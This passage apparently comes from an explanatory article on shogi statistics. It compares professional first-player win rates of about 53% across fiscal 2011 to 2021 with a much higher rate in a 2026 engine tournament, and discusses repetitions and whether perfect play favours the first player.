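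Twenty-eight games is a small sample, and the usual margin of error puts the true rate between about 66% and 93%. Even 66% is far above the rate for professionals. Based on Kosaku's counts, first players won 54.1% of decided professional games in fiscal 2011 and 53.1% in fiscal 2021, and the rate stayed between 52.2% and 54.7% throughout. With about 2,600 games a year, chance alone typically moves the rate by about one point.

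The first player's win rate shows no sign of a trend in these years. First players won 53.2% of games in fiscal 2011–2014, when engines had little influence on openings, and 53.4% in fiscal 2018–2021. Yamamura and Hayashi also found 53% for 1968 to 2019.

When the same position keeps recurring in a professional game, the players normally start again with the other player moving first. If second players had come to see moving second as a serious handicap, they would have had more reason to aim for a repetition. But by Kosaku's counts, repetitions fell from 28 per 1,000 decided games in fiscal 2011–2014 to 18 in fiscal 2018–2021.

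Engines probably benefit more from moving first because they make smaller mistakes. As with ranging rook's slight deficit, the first player's winning chance depends on the ratio of the initial advantage to the typical total of both sides' errors. That ratio has to become about 13 times as large to raise the chance from 53.1% to 83.9%. Smaller errors, openings that increase the first player's advantage, or both could account for the change.

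The Asahi Shimbun also reported concerns at the tournament that engines could eventually find an unbeatable strategy for the first player. Shogi has no hidden information or luck, so perfect play by both sides always leads to the same result. The 2026 games suggest that this result is a win for the first player. Professionals would find such a strategy hard to use because they would have to remember a winning answer to every reply.
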